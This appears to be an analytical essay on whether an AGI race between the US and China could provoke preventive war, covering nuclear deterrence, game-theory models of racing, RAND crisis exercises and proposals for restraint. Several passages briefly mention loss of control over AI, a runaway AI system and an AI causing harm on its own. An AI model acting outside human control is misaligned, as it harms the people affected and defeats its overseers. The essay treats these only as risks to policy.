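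A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, including many that depend on hardware. For illustration, if a strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would succeed only 37 percent of the time. An attacker could tolerate some failures, but one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. No one could rehearse the strike against a real enemy. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the chance of success for such a complicated and untried operation.

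Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, and that defenders can make it harder still with decoys. States can guard against hacking by air-gapping their nuclear systems (cutting them off from outside networks) and protecting the radio links they still need with random codes printed on paper. A successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

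Missile defence has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state can program its missiles before launch, leaving no later signal for AGI to hijack. A state that lost faith in missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities or put them on underwater drones. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move them to large inland lakes.

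Nuclear deterrence is also an argument against fearing a rival's economic growth. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Despite its enormous advantages, the United States has been unable to gain much power over the Kim regime. Fearon doesn't see why an AGI-driven boom would give a country more power over a nuclear-armed rival.

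Critics can always reply by imagining a more powerful AGI, such as one that brainwashes a country's leaders. Fearon admits he has no defence against that. But he argues that if AGI could do anything, racing to build it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. The only rational policy, he says, would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere.

His case is strongest on finding and destroying physical weapons. It is less secure on cyberattack, where he says only that he would be surprised if clever defenders could not protect their communications. He also makes several concessions:

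- AGI could improve the odds of a first strike without making it reliable, and the arms race to restore a secure second strike could be dangerous and expensive.
- In an intense crisis, each side's fear that the other will strike first could lead to war.
- Better targeting could help a state seize territory less vital than a nuclear rival's homeland. Fearon's example is China disabling American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan.
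- An AGI that could find all of a rival's hacks while disabling its command systems might give its owner a large conventional advantage, at least briefly.

Wars over places like Taiwan therefore remain possible. Fearon compares them to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more may beat the side with the larger army.

The September volume's editors reply that leaders might believe in a disarming strike even if it is a "technical fantasy". Brundage agrees, writing that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thought its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. The reply is right that beliefs matter, but it does not show that this fear would lead to war. If A fears that B will soon be able to disarm it, B's own nuclear weapons still work today, and attacking B is still worth −0.1. A would do better to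 build more submarines. An attack would look attractive if A instead falsely believed that it could disarm B, but A's leaders would have to risk their country on an untested plan. Fearon guesses that a premeditated attempt is unlikely for this reason, and because leaders would rarely see enough to gain from one. The danger is greater in a crisis, when a government that already believes an attack is coming has less to gain from waiting, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike.

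### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Fearon says that shorter timelines could be more destabilising because they make panicked responses more likely. His co-contributors Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about this. Kreps prefers quick, visible progress to a long, murky approach. She also expects AGI to calm crises. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose systems produced similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. She proposes separate national and commercial systems with common protocols because she considers a single AGI under the United Nations implausible.

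Brundage sees haste as the hazard. He points out that the superpowers took years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that made the Cold War somewhat stable, and set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He argues that in AI the balance could change within weeks or months. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

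The theory of preventive war supports Brundage on one point. Rapid change leaves less time for concessions, and Burdette and Demelash list the expectation of such change among those that make attack most likely. Kreps is mainly concerned with miscalculation, which secrecy does make worse. But in the abstract of a July RAND paper, Mueller writes that uncertainty about AGI might either make the pressure to attack especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot see clearly. A long period of uncertainty could therefore be safer than Kreps thinks.

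They also assumed very different timelines. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, or 2040 at the earliest. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller fell in between, expecting no AGI before the 2030s, and thought major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

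By late 2026 Brundage's forecast looked better than Kreps's, though parts of it were premature. He had expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, and it was not. But by October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described AI coding agents as playing a crucial role in building AI, and arguably as an early stage of self-improvement. They report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived. Estimates from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts had implied an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

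Faster progress has not brought the clarity Kreps hoped for, though a shorter timeline than hers would also shorten the murky period she feared. Experts disagree about whether AGI already exists, so a government can hardly tell how close its rival is to building it. CNAS finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's, so China and the United States may not be watching for the same thing. A slowdown to let governments catch up, which Brundage's argument would suggest, also looks unlikely. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Martin describes growing alarm about self-improving AI but doubts that companies with competing incentives will slow down.

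## Late 2025 and 2026: models, exercises and plans to make the race less dangerous

Two rivals may fail to slow down even when both would prefer to. The usual way to show this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the game to AGI, which it defines as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks.

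### A game with two countries

In the model, two identical countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster because it gives less priority to reducing risk. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. That country gets a payoff A, and the other gets B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

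By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains from this if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Take some invented numbers: A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a country accelerates if the cost is below 2. With c = 1, one country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at baseline | 6 | 3 |
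| It accelerates | 7 | 5 |

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, though they could have had 6 each.

If c rises to 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5 instead of 6, so neither has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still gets more by accelerating too (3) than by holding back (1), because it bears the cost of the rival's acceleration either way. Two countries can therefore race only because each expects the other to, much as Mitre feared.

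This last result assumes that a second reckless programme adds no danger to the first, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If two accelerated programmes lowered everyone's payoff by 6 instead of 3, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 1 by staying careful and 0 by joining in. A government that is afraid enough of its own AI should therefore hold back even if its rival doesn't.

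The value of coming second matters just as much. If China expects to copy American AGI and use it well, as Mueller suggested it might, B could be 7 for China. With c back at 1, China would gain only 0.75 by accelerating alone and would have no reason to do so. But if the United States still puts B at 2, it will accelerate whatever China does, and China's best response is then to accelerate too. So a race can start even if only one government believes in a large first-mover advantage. Abraham and colleagues leave this case out of their model by assuming that both countries share the same beliefs.

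### Playing the game repeatedly

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Both countries can then stay at baseline under the threat that if either accelerates, both will accelerate in every later round.

In the example with c = 1, ignoring any profits made along the way, suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. A country that cheats then has a 10 percent chance of using its head start, which is worth 7, and a 90 percent chance of ending up in mutual acceleration, which is worth 5. On average it gets 5.2, less than the 6 it would get by keeping to the bargain. Cheating would be the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round were above 50 percent, so restraint is easiest to maintain while AGI seems distant.

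Interim profits complicate this. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a round. Each country earns C in such a round if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. Rearranged, Abraham and colleagues' condition for lasting restraint is

p/(1 − p) × (C − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

When p is close to 1, the first term outweighs the rest, and restraint lasts if careful development earns more than racing in the meantime. It is far from obvious that careful development does earn more, since companies that attract investment by releasing one model after another presumably think racing does.

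Abraham and colleagues stress that the threat works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated. In the example without interim profits, a country that could accelerate in secret for seven rounds would do better by cheating. The observability problem Arnold raised against MAIM therefore applies to agreements too. The model also understates the temptation to cheat, because it assumes that accelerating affects who gets AGI but not when. A real crash programme would probably bring AGI sooner and leave less time for punishment.

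Neither country in this model can attack the other, and war appears only as one of the dangers included in c. The model can therefore explain why states would race but not whether they would fight. Philip Root added sabotage and pre-emptive strikes in the paper RAND published in June 2026. In his basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. This supports the prediction by MAIM's proponents that states would sabotage each other. It gives less support to their hope that the threat of sabotage alone would be enough, since both sides in the game carry it out.

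Root finds that repeated play strengthens the incentives to compete, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. The effect of repetition evidently depends largely on the payoffs that the modeller chooses. Root also finds, however, that dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control, could give rivals a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. A higher c has a similar effect in the simpler model.

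### Rehearsing a crisis

Both models take beliefs about AGI as given, whereas participants in RAND's Day After AGI exercises argue about what to believe. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 sessions over about a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. Each session lasts two hours, so the total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about 13 players per session. According to RAND's account of the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players act as the US president's senior national security officials. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group recommends a response to the president.

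*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American spies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company passes a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for government support.

Players had to judge whether either claim was credible, and they wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. They also discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

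The players disagreed most about what coming second would mean. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about safety than about China were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

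Burdette and Demelash had warned about this kind of reasoning, and here it appeared in people who at least resemble the officials concerned. But Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs to players at random. People who already favour confrontation may also be readier to believe in a first-mover advantage. If so, changing that belief would do less to calm them. "More aggressive" also covers much more than military attack. Nobody played the Chinese government, whose moonshot was scripted, so the exercise couldn't show how Beijing would react to what the Americans did.

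Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a separate game that does have teams for rival governments, typically including China and the United States. The game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also found that technology companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but often neglected it internally.

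This gives some support to the fear that the losing side would attack, although Burdette and Demelash expected the greater danger to come from a leader defending its monopoly. It is little evidence of how often either would happen, because players face no real consequences for starting a war and a game is more interesting if something happens. Role-play is better for finding options and misunderstandings that planners had missed, and Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as preparedness rather than prediction.

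### Three ways to discourage an attack

A state can try to dissuade rival leaders who might be tempted to attack its AI programme. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the possible measures into three approaches.

**Protect and preempt** is mostly deterrence by denial. Most of the spending and the slowdown in AI progress come up front, and the protection may be worth little if it leaves gaps. A data centre that can survive a missile may still be vulnerable to hackers, and its staff to bribery or assassination. A state can also strike first at the forces that threaten its AI programme, but that is itself a preventive attack and could start the war it was meant to avoid.

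**Threaten and respond.** The United States and China already have powerful armed forces, so threatening retaliation may cost them less than guarding everything. But such threats are hard to make credible, especially after a small or deniable attack. Threatening to destroy the attacker's AI programme may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own programme to destroy a better one. Mueller notes that placing likely targets near civilians can make a threat of escalation more believable, although the proponents of MAIM recommend keeping them away from civilians.

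**Reassure and reward.** A state can make peace more attractive to its rival, for example by sharing technology or opening its programme to outside scrutiny. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that went to war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race might feel similarly desperate. But reputations change slowly, and a state can withdraw its rewards later. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

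The approaches partly conflict. A government can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed as a sign of good faith, and technology shared to ease suspicion may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore starts with measures that do little harm to the other approaches. He wants governments to get better at identifying who carried out a covert attack, to remove obvious weak points and to talk to each other about shared risks. These steps are sensible but modest. The American government has limited influence over the companies that own most of the targets, and Mueller expects them to resist costly protection unless they're convinced they need it.

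### Living with a rival's AGI

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, builds on the idea of protection. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster however the race goes, but they do not want it to slow down and do not offer a plan for winning. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They take inspiration from developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

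The strategy raises B in Abraham and colleagues' model. A country that can cope with coming second has less to gain from racing and less reason to attack a leader. Unlike an agreement, the strategy doesn't depend on the rival's cooperation.

The main weakness is the assumption that the country would have time to adapt. If AGI gave its first owner a decisive advantage within weeks, a state that was still developing countermeasures would be too late. A rival may also be unable to tell a countermeasure from a weapon. Mueller argues in his chapter that most measures to protect an AI industry give a state little power to attack anyone. This is true of spare data centres, but much less clearly true of military systems built to defeat an opponent's AI.

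### Promises not to attack

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would add a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, which the United States could make official doctrine. Each would watch the other's progress closely, and the United States would keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare society as a whole for AI-related disasters by improving cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and practising how to operate when systems fail.

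He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Results in biology, for instance, would still need testing, and factories would still have to make new products. If so, no country could take control of everything in a single moment, and there would be little point in starting a war to prevent it. The greater danger would be a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own, and bombing a rival's data centres would solve few of these.

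Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to settle the matter. A promise not to attack also suffers from the commitment problem, since a government that suddenly expected permanent defeat would have good reason to break it. He concedes that a single profound threshold could change everything. His plan relies on resilience to absorb that shock, but it is much better suited to the gradual transition he expects. If superintelligence arrived gradually, the temptation to attack would be weaker anyway, so the promises would matter most if it arrived suddenly, when they would be least reliable.

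### An AI cartel

Mueller and Mazarr both leave AI largely unregulated between states. Vaynman and Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why an arms control treaty would be difficult. Because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, inspectors would need to see code, training data and how a country uses its models, which could reveal its military weaknesses and its companies' secrets. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals much less about a country's military.

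Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military AI recognisable. A small "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree to put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware or develop them on separate networks. Members could refuse to share military AI with countries that did not comply, much as nuclear exporters attach conditions to their sales. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

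Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that all this depends on two conditions: being first to AGI does not give a state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its rivals, and no state can keep a secret lead for long. If leaders believed that those conditions held, they would already have much less reason to fear the race. The cartel would also do little about the laboratories themselves, because a rival can't learn anything about a private company's training run from a watermark in a missile's guidance system.

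### What governments did in 2026

The value of these plans depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about AGI. Mazarr judged that neither side yet expected a sudden and decisive shift in power. American officials assumed the United States was ahead and would stay ahead, while most reports on Chinese thinking described a long competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as building the best model. CNAS found in August that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

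The US and Chinese governments also began talking about AI. Their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. In September the two governments held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). They agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits again in November and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

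US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. Such a warning could keep a government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate cyberattack. Neither government would learn from it how close the other was to AGI. On 17 November, before the next round of talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.
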